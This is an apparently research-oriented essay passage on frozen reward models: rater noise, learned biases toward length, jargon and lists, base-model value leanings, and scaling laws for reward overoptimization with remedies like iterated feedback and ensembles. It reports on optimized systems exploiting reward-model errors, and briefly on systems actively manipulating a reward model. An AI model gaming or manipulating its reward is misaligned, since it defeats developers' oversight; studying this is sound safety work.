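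Before the reward model was trained on the dialogues, harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85. Afterwards it raised the score by 2.09, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. This is good evidence that the raters' judgments changed how the model scores the quality they were supposed to judge. Eloquence still added 0.81 points, down from 1.40, so training weakened its influence without removing it. The developer did not intend eloquence to affect the score, but if the raters did like eloquent writing, a faithful model of their judgments should reward it.

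The second model scored the raters' choice higher in 74% of the pairs, compared with 57% for the first. In the other 26%, its scores did not favor the raters' choice, even though it had trained on this dataset. In 8% of all pairs, the first model's scores matched the raters' choice but the second model's did not.

Only part of that 26% is a loss, because even a model that always sided with the majority would contradict individual raters. The InstructGPT figures allow a rough estimate of how often. Suppose each rater independently picks the majority's choice with the same probability p on every pair. Two raters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals InstructGPT's 72.6% when p is about 84%. If the crowdworkers were about as consistent, a perfect model of the majority would still differ from them in about 16% of pairs, and the reward model's own errors would account for the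 other 10 points.

Revel and colleagues found signs of noisy data too. GPT-4 labeled the two responses as no different in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of pairs. When it labeled them as different, its label matched the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but in only 34% of the pairs that both got wrong. Perhaps the raters made mistakes in those cases, or language models share a standard of harmlessness that differs from the raters'. The study's data can't distinguish between these explanations, because its feature labels come from a language model, and Revel and colleagues report that some labels change when a different language model assigns them.

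Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, avoid part of this problem by asking people. They had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest much the same. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. Four reward models then scored the same pairs.

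On average, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and in more than half for vagueness and jargon. The correlation between a feature and people's preferences averaged −0.12, so people mildly disliked the exaggerated versions. For a strong reward model, it averaged +0.36. List formatting was an exception. People liked lists almost as much as the models did, and the two disagreed in only about 15% of cases. Flattery was less of a problem than the paper's title suggests, since the reward models chose sycophantic responses about as often as people did. General-purpose chatbots acting as judges strongly favoured those responses, choosing them in roughly 75 to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people.

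The training data partly explains the mismatch. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one response contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. This preference is slight, and raters may have been choosing expert answers that happened to contain jargon. A network can still learn to favor jargon where there is no expertise, just as it can learn to favor length where there is no thoroughness. However, the people in the experiment were not the original raters, and they saw each feature in isolation, which probably made it more noticeable. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from differences between the two groups or in how they were asked, rather than from an error in the weights.

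The researchers added comparisons in which the exaggerated version loses, which reduced the average conflict from 39.4% to 32.5% with little change in scores on a standard test of reward models. But conflict over sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models had not overvalued flattery to begin with and now penalized it more than people did. Such corrections may well make a reward model more useful for training, but they also add the researchers' judgments to the raters', and the final weights don't separate the two.

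### What the weights add to the dataset

Besides scoring pairs that nobody judged, the weights can improve on the dataset for pairs that someone did judge. An entry that records one person's choice may be a slip or an eccentric opinion, and among the InstructGPT raters, a second person would have disagreed more than a quarter of the time. Because a reward model has learned from thousands of related entries, its score can be a better guide than the single entry to what most of the raters would have said. Pooling entries helps with random slips but not with the shared habits and confusions that Bharadwaj and colleagues describe, because those do not cancel out.

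Nobody can work backwards from a reward model's weights to the full set of comparisons it was trained on. A split of three raters against two gives the same best-fitting score gap, 0.405, as 30,000 against 20,000, and the gap does not show which split produced it. Anyone who has the comparisons can count the disagreements, use tools that describe a dataset's preferences in words, or train a new reward model. If the entries include names and dates, they can also train a separate model for each group of raters or each year.

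## How much of what is stored comes from the raters and how much from the base model?

Training on the raters' comparisons only adjusts weights that the base model already had, so a frozen reward model reflects both the base model and the raters. A score that comes mostly from the base model fails the test of dependence.

The raters clearly have some influence, since Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward model preferred harmful responses far less often when they trained it on judgments of harmlessness instead of helpfulness. But those raters had judged harmlessness directly. The base model could matter more for questions that the comparisons hardly cover, which often include broad questions about what is good or important.

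### Scoring every possible answer

Christian and colleagues studied ten open reward models using a method they developed called exhaustive token search. They gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the response. A token is a word, part of a word or symbol that a language model handles as one unit. Models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and models built on Google's Gemma have about 256,000. Sorting the scores ranks every token, so the researchers did not have to guess which answers to test.

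Two of the ten models came from the same developer, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "love", followed by words such as "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, with "love" and "life" close behind and "opportunity" a little lower. The lowest-scoring items were mostly slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model, and mostly fragments of computer code in the Llama-based one. The 2025 paper suggests that harmlessness training had affected the first model more strongly, and helpfulness training the second. But according to a later paper by the same group, the developer had used the same preference data for both. If so, something else must explain the difference, most likely the base model.

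The scores also depend on how the question is worded. Many tokens scored low as both "the best thing ever" and "the worst thing ever", and a few noncommittal ones, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored high as both. If the scores expressed one consistent ordering of good and bad things, one ranking would be roughly the reverse of the other. For the "best" prompt, scores varied more among positive words than among negative ones. For the "worst" prompt, the pattern reversed on average, though only five of the ten models showed the reversal. People show a similar framing effect when they pay more attention to a holiday's attractions in choosing it and to its drawbacks in cancelling it. A later reader therefore can't learn what the raters thought worst from the bottom of the list of best things. Raters normally say which response is better, so the comparisons may contain little about how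 bad the bad ones are.

Christian and colleagues also found that common words tend to score higher than rare ones. This held for all ten models when the prompt asked for the "best" thing, and for seven when it asked for the "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could explain some of this. After the researchers controlled for each word's emotional tone, the effect remained in only two models for "best" but in eight for "worst". How common a word is has nothing to do with whether it names a good thing, but base models learn which words are common because they train by predicting text. The paper suggests that this knowledge carries over into the scores, though it has not shown that this is the cause.

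The most troubling result is that the reward models gave low scores to terms for Black people, gay people and Jews. The researchers compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where about 12,500 volunteers had compared thousands of things, people and concepts in pairs. The volunteers' choices placed "Black people" at about rank 203 out of more than 7,300 items, while the reward models' average rank for the same item was 6,591. The website's users were not a representative sample and saw pictures with each item, but this could hardly explain a difference of more than 6,000 places. Christian and colleagues think the low scores may be a side effect of harmlessness training. Text that mentions minorities is often abusive in the training data, so it often appears among the rejected responses, and a network can learn to lower the score for the mention as well as for the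 abuse. If they are right, the low scores did come from the raters' choices, but the raters were condemning the abuse. The mention got a score of its own because it accompanied what they judged, as jargon and length did.

### Tracing values to the base model

The ten models allow only a rough estimate of the base model's influence. Whether two models shared a base explained 27% of the variation in how far their rankings differed (R² = 0.27), which is not the same as the share of a model's values that comes from its base. Christian and colleagues then added developer, parameter count and position on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, to the regression. Leaderboard position accounted for most of the pattern, and the base model's separate contribution was small. But the three large Gemma-based models were near the top of that leaderboard and the Llama-based ones were mostly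 further down, so the effects of base model and leaderboard position are hard to separate with only ten models.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the base model's influence more directly. They used a dictionary that psychologists had built and validated for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers a person's own goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". The team had ten leading reward models score the dictionary's words as answers to 54 prompts, 27 asking for the best thing and 27 for the worst.

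The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When the models scored answers for the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as it should if the scores concern value. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a medium-sized effect, so the two groups overlap a good deal. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their top ten answers, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 and 0.

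The 54 prompts are rewordings of two questions, so they show that the result holds across phrasings but not that it extends to other topics. Results from a second dictionary, of moral terms, were less consistent. For positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. Only the difference on care reversed for negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models ranked the words higher whether the question asked for the best or the worst thing, which suggests that those scores partly reflect familiarity with the words rather than approval of what they name.

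The group then looked for the same difference in the base models from which the reward models were built. A base model doesn't produce scores, but it assigns a probability to each possible next word. When prompted to name the best thing, Llama gave relatively high probability to agency words, and Gemma to communion words. The same was true of both the versions trained to follow instructions and the earlier versions trained only on text.

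They also asked which reward function would turn one language model into the other. Under the usual KL penalty, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e raised to a multiple of its reward. Dividing the new probability by the old one and taking the logarithm therefore recovers the reward, up to scale and a constant for each prompt. For words that neither model would ever say, the ratio can be huge and meaningless, so the group weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

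score = ½ (p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

where p is the word's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. If Gemma gives a word 10% and Llama gives it 40%, the score is 0.25 × ln 4, or about 0.35. In a comparison of two small models, the highest score out of more than 85,000 tokens went to "Freedom", and the lowest, apart from a formatting mark, went to "Love". "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap usually grew with size.

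### Training different base models on the same comparisons

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models to see how far the raters' choices can override these differences. They started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, and trained both on the same comparisons with the same settings. They saved a copy every thousand steps and scored the vocabulary again.

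Training moved the two models towards each other. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy". The comparisons therefore contained information about both kinds of value, and training stored it in the weights. But on a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the two rankings didn't change much after about the first third of training, and a gap remained between them. The table compares this with the team's other results.

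| Base models | Comparisons | Difference on agency and communion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | About 77,000 | Narrows early, then stays |
| Llama and Gemma | About 100,000 | Largely mitigated |
| Qwen and either of the others | About 100,000 | Does not close |
| Llama and Gemma, in reward models that other researchers built | More than 630,000 | Still large |

The reward model based on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaned even further towards communion than the Gemma-based one. Its distance from the others did not narrow on the 77,000 comparisons.

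The figure of 630,000 is less alarming than it looks, partly because the researchers who built those models used a method that deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its leanings. Christian and colleagues say that separating the two effects would take further experiments. Their own models were small, and they trained them with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a limited set of additions to them. Training all the weights might remove more of the base model's influence. On the other hand, these results cover only two dimensions of value, and removing differences on many others could require more comparisons.

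Relying on single words is a more serious limitation. People seldom ask a chatbot for the greatest thing ever in one word, so the raters' choices relate to that question only indirectly. The 2025 paper reports similar patterns from a search for high-scoring responses of several tokens, but nobody has shown that base models differ as much on full answers to practical questions.

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found something similar with whole phrases, though in language models rather than reward models. They trained models using all eight combinations of two base models, two feedback datasets and two training methods. Each model chose what a speaker would say to someone whose cake, for example, deserved one star out of five. From many such choices, they estimated how much weight the model put on giving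 information and how much on making the listener feel good. Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues led to more weight on feelings than UltraFeedback did. But with either dataset, the Qwen-based models put more weight on information than the Llama-based ones. Feedback shifted the balance each base model started with, but the two did not converge. Training made only one pass through the preference data, so longer training might have brought them closer.

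### Two archives of the same judgments

Base models with the same design and source of text can still lead to different reward models. For *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of a Google language model from scratch. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set their starting weights and which part of a shared text collection each one read. The team then trained five reward models from each copy, using the same comparisons but a different seed for this second stage. On new comparisons from the helpfulness dataset, the largest of these models predicted the raters' choice 69.2% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 percentage points between models.

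By that measure the models were interchangeable. The researchers then had each one pick the best of several new responses to the same prompt.

| Responses to choose from | Same pick, different base copies | Same pick, same base copy | Same pick by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 86% | 50% |
| 4 | 67% | 75% | 25% |
| 16 | 44% | 55% | 6% |
| 32 | 35% | 47% | 3% |

Given the same 16 responses, two reward models built on different copies of the base model gave their top score to different responses more than half the time. Most of this disagreement also appears between models that share a base copy, so it comes from chance in the second stage of training. Changing the base copy adds about 11 percentage points. Some of the disagreements must be between responses of nearly equal quality, where the choice hardly matters.

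Suppose two institutions each freeze a reward model in the same year, fitted to the same comparisons, but one starts from Llama and the other from Gemma. Both models could predict the raters' choices equally well, and they would probably agree on most pairs of ordinary responses. But when scoring answers to the question of what is best in life, one may rank freedom first and the other love. Testing them on more of the original comparisons wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because both already fit those. A later reader who had only one of the files would have no sign that the same judgments could have produced a different answer.

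### Is the base model's text also a record?

A defender of the archive might welcome the base model's influence. People wrote most of the text it learned from, and they far outnumber the few dozen contractors a developer hires as raters. If the purpose is to preserve what people in general valued, a model that draws on this text could be a broader record than one that reflects only the raters. The network also needs the text to make sense of the raters' comparisons, because that is where it learns what a word like "courteous" means.

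The second point is right, but it justifies only part of what the base model contributes. Knowing what "love" and "freedom" mean does not require ranking one above the other, and the ranking is what differs between Llama and Gemma.

There are more objections to the first point. Both families were trained largely on text from the same era, so they should agree if each faithfully recorded the values expressed in that text. They disagree, so at least one must have picked up something else, perhaps from how its developer selected and filtered the text, and the files don't show which one did. The differences in the random-seed experiment are even harder to explain as a record of human values, because the text collection was the same and nobody's values changed between seeds.

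The base model's training text is also a different kind of evidence about values from the raters' judgments. A novel can describe cruelty without approving of it, and people write a great deal about things they fear. Word frequency seems to affect the scores, even though it doesn't measure how much anyone cares about what a word describes. The text also comes from many periods, since a collection gathered in 2024 can include books written centuries earlier. A base model may well preserve something about human values, but storing that in the same weights as the raters' judgments makes both harder to date and attribute.

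### Trusting only what several models share

Anyone who still has the raters' comparisons can partly separate the raters' influence from the base model's. They can train reward models on the same comparisons, starting from several base models, and rely only on the orderings that all the reward models share. A preference that appears with Llama but disappears with Gemma or Qwen probably didn't come from the raters alone. This check would have shown that the ranking of freedom and love was unsettled.

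The check works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, and language models from different companies often make the same ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. One proposed cause is overlapping training text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that this happens more with more accurate models. A later institution with better base models might therefore get more agreement without more independent evidence.

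Using different families does help somewhat. In tests of reasoning, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between families. If n models have equally large errors and every pair has correlation ρ, averaging them reduces error only as much as averaging this many independent models:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

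With ρ at 0.47, five models are worth about 1.7 independent ones. Adding more never brings the total above 1/0.47, or about 2.1.

These figures come from forecasting and reasoning, where answers can be checked. Evidence from judgments of quality suggests the same thing. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that language models judging responses were about as correlated across providers as within the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that automated judges agreed with each other more than with human labels. Its data could not show whether the cause was shared training text, unwritten conventions, or disagreement among the human raters.

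Reward models show the same pattern. On the EloEverything items, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.55 between two reward models, but only 0.29 between a reward model and the website's users. This means that two reward models put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, while a model and the users did so about 65% of the time. The models were also nearly unanimous in some of their worst judgments. Black people had an average rank of 6,591 out of about 7,300, which is possible only if most of the ten models placed them near the bottom, whichever base model they started from. Someone who took whatever the models agreed on to be a value of the period would have included this judgment.

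Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models can share tendencies that the raters' comparisons do not explain. When they trained a language model against the average of five reward models, each built from a different copy of the base model, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about half. Lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the raters' data, so the raters had shown no preference for them. Agreement among reward models therefore does not prove that a preference came from the raters.

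A stricter check would be to fit each base model a second time with every choice reversed, so that the rejected response counts as preferred. An ordering that stays the same after the reversal can't have come from the raters' choices. This check would probably catch the lists. But if the low scores for minorities come from harmlessness comparisons, they would reverse along with the choices and pass the check, even though no rater meant to express them.

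## What happens when a system is optimized against the frozen scores?

Two reward models that predict raters' choices equally well often pick different winners from 16 responses to the same prompt. Picking the highest-scoring of many responses is a mild form of optimization, and it requires more of a reward model than ranking two ordinary responses does. Reinforcement learning requires even more, because it keeps changing a language model to produce responses that score higher. Developers have studied how this optimization affects response quality since at least 2022, mostly to find out how long they can safely train. Their results also show how far anyone could rely on a frozen reward model's scores once a system is optimized to raise them.

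### Why a high score selects for errors

Suppose a response's score is its true quality, meaning what the raters would have thought of it, plus an independent error. Take a thousand responses whose quality and errors each have a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring response will score about 4.6 points above average. Because the two spreads are equal, about half of that lead, or 2.3 points, comes from quality and the other half from error. The best response in the batch is about 3.2 points above average in quality, but someone who chooses by score will usually miss it.

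Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for normally distributed quality and errors:

expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

With this problem alone, optimizing harder would still improve quality, but by less than the scores suggest. For quality to fall, the errors have to get worse as the scores rise. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. Longer answers may have been better among those the raters compared, but a language model trained on the scores then writes answers far longer than any the raters saw, and the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Gao and colleagues think such failures outside the training distribution explain most of the declines they observed.

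"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also describes a system that actively manipulates the reward model, a case its experiments were not expected to capture. The paper considered the language models of 2022 too weak to do this, and warned that its results might not hold for systems that can. Someone who keeps a reward model for decades has to expect such systems.

### How much optimization before quality falls

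Measuring these effects with people would have required a huge number of judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. The gold model judged 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

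One method was best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and the proxy picks the highest-scoring one. This changes no weights, but it does change which responses come out, and the KL divergence from the original model has a simple formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The other method was reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence, which behaves more like a distance than the divergence itself, and found that two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

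Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the original model. The coefficient α describes how much optimization helps, and β describes how much the proxy's errors reduce that benefit. Both depend on the method and the reward model. For illustration, let α be 1 and β be 0.25 in the best-of-N formula.

| Responses to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
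|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The gain is greatest at about 150 responses. At 24 million, the response with the highest proxy score is on average no better than one picked at random. A reader who generates a thousand answers to a moral question and keeps the top-scoring one would gain 0.95, slightly less than they would gain from 150 answers with much less work. With real coefficients, the peak could come at fewer or more responses.

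Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both while the gold reward improves and while it then declines. With the same values of α and β in its formula, the gold reward would peak at d ≈ 20, a KL divergence of about 400. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

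The team chose the best-of-N formula using data with N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000. Proxies with more parameters had a smaller β, so quality held up for longer. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. This is mildly reassuring if more capable systems will be optimizing against old reward models, though the evidence comes from only two sizes of model.

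Methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization, often have the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three of them on summaries of Reddit posts, using language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones. Performance again rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates well. When the KL limit was loose, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. One method, IPO, showed little or no decline with the largest model. Still, freezing a language model trained in this way, instead of a reward model, would not generally avoid the problem.

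The gold model in these experiments stands in for the raters. A fall in gold reward therefore means the proxy no longer agrees with the judge whose choices it learned from, which is a failure of fidelity as well as robustness. Gao and colleagues point out that raters can also choose a response that only appears to be what they want. Their experiments leave this out, so optimizing against a model of real people could also fail in ways they don't show.

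### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but they could not find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They start with a simplified model. There is a large collection of possible responses, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses suitable. The system has the results of M comparisons, and its choices can differ from those of a starting policy, which knows nothing about the rewards, by a KL divergence of at most K. Its average gain in gold reward then obeys

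gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two quantities in the braces sets the limit, and each comes from its own short argument.

The argument for K is that very high rewards are rare under a normal distribution, so the starting policy seldom picks responses that earn them, and a system can pick them more often only by moving away from that policy. For any positive number t, a standard inequality limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2. This limit is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This also explains why gold reward in the earlier experiments rose at first roughly in proportion to d.

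The number of comparisons, M, limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Since the rewards are independent, the results give no information about any other response, so choosing one that wasn't compared brings no gain on average. About 2pM of the compared responses suit the current prompt. Even with their exact rewards, a system could do no better than choose the best one, whose reward is on average at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also show that a system can come close to this limit. If raters compare every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses, the results rank the whole set, and the system can choose the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt.

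The next table gives the ceiling when every response suits every prompt (p = 1), along with the KL divergence beyond which the number of comparisons becomes the limit.

| Comparisons | Greatest possible gain, in units of σ | KL divergence at which the data become the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.90 | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 4.45 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 4.94 | 12.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.39 | 14.5 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.54 | 21.4 |

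Increasing the number of comparisons from 100,000 to a million raises the ceiling by only about 9%. If 1% of responses suit any given prompt, the same increase raises it by about 14%.

The team tested whether real reward models follow this pattern, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A small language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model judged them in 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, adding more prompts for each larger training set. They then had each proxy choose among N responses to 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward it reached at any N.

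For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. For the larger proxies, the √(log M) curve explained 97 to 99%. Another version sampled the gold model's choices from Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed about a third of the labels, and the curve still explained around 95 to 96%.

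A curve based on log M, without the square root, fit almost as well. It explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy and fit slightly better when the labels were noisy. Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million increases log M by 20% and its square root by about 10%, so returns diminish quickly on either curve, but the choice between them makes some difference to forecasts.

The ceiling may not apply directly to a reward model trained on people's judgments. The judgments here all came from one 70-billion-parameter model, which is presumably more consistent than a group of raters. The gold rewards also weren't normally distributed. For all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distribution had a longer tail on the low side. The curve fitted anyway, which suggests that the exact shape of the distribution doesn't matter much.

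The assumption of independence is harder to accept. Reward models are useful because similar responses tend to deserve similar scores, so a comparison carries information about responses that nobody compared. The test prompts in the experiment were all new, so the proxies could hardly have gained anything on them if rewards had been independent, yet they did. The experiment therefore supports the shape of the curve more than the explanation for it. The ceiling also applies only to the gain over a starting policy that knows nothing about what people like. A later language model that already writes better answers starts from a higher point, and the number of stored comparisons does not limit how high that point can be.

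### What freezing gives up

M does not change after a freeze. Training longer on the old comparisons is no substitute for adding new ones. When Gao and colleagues went through the same data four times instead of once, the gold reward did not change, but it improved substantially when they used four times as many comparisons.

If the ceiling rises as slowly as Aouad and colleagues found, though, missing out on more comparisons of the same kind matters little. Losing the chance to choose new comparisons in response to what an optimized system does matters more. Aouad and colleagues assume that somebody picks the pairs in advance, without knowing anything about the rewards. In practice, a developer whose language model has begun to write overly long answers can show those answers to raters. The raters reject them, and a new reward model trained on their choices no longer makes that mistake.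 A few such comparisons can help more than many thousands of ordinary ones because they target errors that the optimization has exposed.

Gao and colleagues estimated what this is worth. Suppose a developer covers a total distance d in k equal rounds of reinforcement learning and trains a new reward model after each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

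With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 4, the gain is 2.61 from a single round and 4.00 from four rounds. The extra term, βd log k, grows with the distance covered, so fresh feedback helps most when the optimization is strong. Fresh feedback doesn't reduce the ordinary loss from selecting errors that happen to raise the score, which α already includes.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF in simulations, again with a gold model in place of people. Overoptimization decreased with each round as the reward models got closer to the gold model. The improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization always remained. Starting each round from the original language model was the most reliable approach, though it left less room for optimization.

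A frozen reward model can't get this help later. The original raters may have died or changed their minds. New raters are available, but by then AI systems may have changed what those raters want. Correcting the old scores with new ratings may produce a better reward model, but it would no longer show only what people judged before the change. When a new rater disagrees with a high score, the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the reward model was wrong about the original raters or people's values have changed.

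Developers could do some of this work before freezing a reward model by optimizing language models against it, showing the results to raters of the period and retraining the reward model on their judgments. In simulation, the gains levelled off after about three rounds, so a few rounds before the freeze might capture most of the benefit. The raters could mark down the most obvious tricks, but only those that the systems of their time were able to find, and later systems may find others.

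### Stopping early

A user of the frozen scores could optimize less, for instance by adding a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked like stopping the training early. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold reward was no higher with the penalty than without it. Limiting optimization this way can keep the gold reward from declining, but it doesn't raise its peak. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

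A developer also has to know where to stop optimizing. Asking raters about responses at several distances shows where quality peaks. Long after the freeze, those raters are no longer available, and the frozen score can't reveal the peak because it keeps rising past it. As a rough guide, the KL budget can grow with log(pM), following the formula of Aouad and colleagues. But p is a simplified measure of how far judgments about one prompt carry over to others, and its value for real chatbot data is unknown. The table's figure of 12.2 for 100,000 comparisons is also where an ideal procedure stops gaining, and an actual reward model could go wrong well before that. It would be safer to measure the peak while the raters are still available and store the result with the weights.

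Even a well-chosen limit on divergence applies only to the starting model it was chosen for. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the KL penalty does not correct a reward model's errors, and that it gives less protection when the compared responses came from a different language model from the one being trained. An institution in 2070 would probably start from a language model of its own time. That model's responses could be very different from those the raters compared even at zero divergence, before any optimization. The institution could avoid this by starting from the original language model, but it would then give up the new model's abilities.

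KL divergence does not measure how serious a change is. A language model can change in many ways that have nothing to do with the reward, and these use up the allowed divergence without doing good or harm. A small, targeted change can alter the model's behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence. If the original model gives a disastrous response 1 time in 100,000 and the optimized model gives it 1 time in 1,000, that change adds only about 0.004 nats.

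### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Another remedy is to freeze several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that a response overrated by one will not be overrated by the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) argued that this works well, based on experiments with simulated labels. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human comparisons, were less optimistic.

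Researchers trained ensembles of five reward models and used them to pick the best of several summaries of a Reddit post. They then used a larger reward model to estimate how often the chosen summary was better than one from the original language model.

| What picks the summary | Share of summaries better than the original model's |
|---|---|
| A single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five reward models built on the same base copy | 87.3% |
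| Five reward models built on different base copies | 90.0% |

An ensemble therefore helps, and a more varied one helps more. The differences were clearer under reinforcement learning, which moves the language model much further. With single reward models, the larger model's scores often fell while the training score kept rising. This also happened with many of the ensembles whose members shared a base copy. It was rare when the members had different base copies, and happened only with the smallest reward models tested.

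The ensembles did not remove the errors their members shared. Under training, chatbot answers contained more lists, summaries became about twice as long, and the longest passage they copied from the original post also doubled in length, though raters had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying. When the team trained a language model to write summaries that agreed with their source, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with few specific claims is unlikely to be wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about close calls, where their uncertainty is realistic. Far from the training data, the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, which makes the ensemble look confident when it is wrong.

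The choice of judge also mattered. The larger reward model, which served as the judge, was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. Replacing it with a general-purpose language model not trained on those comparisons revealed more cases in which further training made the results worse. An institution that uses one reward model to check another fitted to the same comparisons would probably notice overoptimization too late.

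A pessimistic scoring rule lowers a response's score when the members disagree. It might use the lowest of the five scores, or the average minus the standard deviation. If five models score a response 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1, the average is 3, the average minus the standard deviation is 1, and the lowest score is −1. A response then has to score well on all the models, which discourages a system from exploiting one model's quirks. This approach has some theoretical support. Aouad and colleagues mention a result for simple reward functions in which training on the best-fitting scores can fail while training on pessimistic ones succeeds, as long as the comparisons cover the relevant responses well enough.

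In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the plain average usually did as well as the pessimistic rules. Those rules did slightly better only for summaries scored by the smaller reward models, and taking the lowest score was generally worse than the alternatives. One would expect this if the models mostly share their remaining errors, because a rule that penalizes disagreement has no effect where the models agree.

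Pessimistic scoring, which takes the lowest of several models' scores, also requires those scores to be comparable. The comparisons used in training leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, and if that constant differs between models, the lowest score is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero. For frozen models trained without this term, a user could remove the constant by subtracting each model's score for an agreed reference response to the same prompt.

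Researchers have since tried to make ensembles more efficient or more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that put several scoring heads on one shared network and others that average the weights of separately trained reward models. These save computing power, but a shared network makes the members more likely to make the same mistakes. All such methods need the original comparisons, so developers must either train the ensemble before the freeze or keep the data for someone else to use.

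### Capable agents with a fixed goal

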